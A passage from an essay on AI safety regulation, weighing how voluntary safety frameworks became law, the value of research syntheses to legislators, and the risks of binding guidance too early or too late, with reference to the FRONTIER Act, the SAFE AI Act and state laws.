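The history of safety frameworks suggests that guidance can become law fairly quickly. Companies voluntarily promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and by January 2026, less than two years later, California law required them of large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, even though the US federal government had opposed state regulation. This history doesn't prove that a synthesis can have the same effect, since the frameworks came from companies and summits.

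This route also affects how to judge the *International AI Safety Report*, which is written for policymakers. Its lack of instructions for developers is therefore not a defect in itself. If the report helps legislators write one good requirement, it could achieve more than a report that developers admire but don't act on. But legislators are busy too, and there is little evidence on whether sending them research changes their decisions.

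A synthesis is most useful to a regulator when it is specific. An auditor can check whether a company tested if a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, but not whether the company took biological risks seriously. The wording of the law matters just as much. If the law only requires a company to describe how it approaches best practice, the company may be able to comply by describing an approach that takes little effort. And if best practice means whatever the industry agrees on, the companies that do the least have a say in setting the standard.

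### The case against binding too early

Bad guidance does more harm when it is legally binding. A doctor can depart from a guideline she thinks is wrong for her patient. The Pakistani doctors who avoided the first-choice antibiotics because of local resistance were probably right to do so, and the threat of fines would have made that harder. Even good evidence can cause harm when people apply it to patients unlike those studied, as some Ontario doctors seem to have done with spironolactone.

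AI safety evidence is weaker than the evidence for spironolactone, and it changes faster. A law that names a specific test could oblige companies to keep running it after researchers find that it misses the danger. Companies might also train their models to pass the test, much as some endoscopists gamed their figures. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, makes the general objection in a statement carried by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He would prefer competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

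Verifiers don't solve the problem of thin evidence, because they too need to know what makes a company safe. They also barely exist yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws immediately, while the market of private verifiers would take years to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

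Delay also carries risks. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the bill in early December 2026, those measures would not have applied until mid-2028, several generations of models later. If legislators also waited for the kind of evidence that supports eye examinations, they might not get it until after a disaster.

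The objection is strongest against laws that fix technical details and much weaker against duties to publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. Those duties don't depend on knowing which test works best, and incident reports would help researchers find out. California and New York have mostly chosen duties of this kind. However, a company can meet them with a weak framework, so regulators would still need the power to set minimum requirements and revise them as the evidence changes. Liability for severe harm would also give companies a reason to go beyond a weak framework, without requiring legislators to choose the precautions in advance. But liability appears only as a principle in the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, and courts would need a workable standard for when a developer had been careless.
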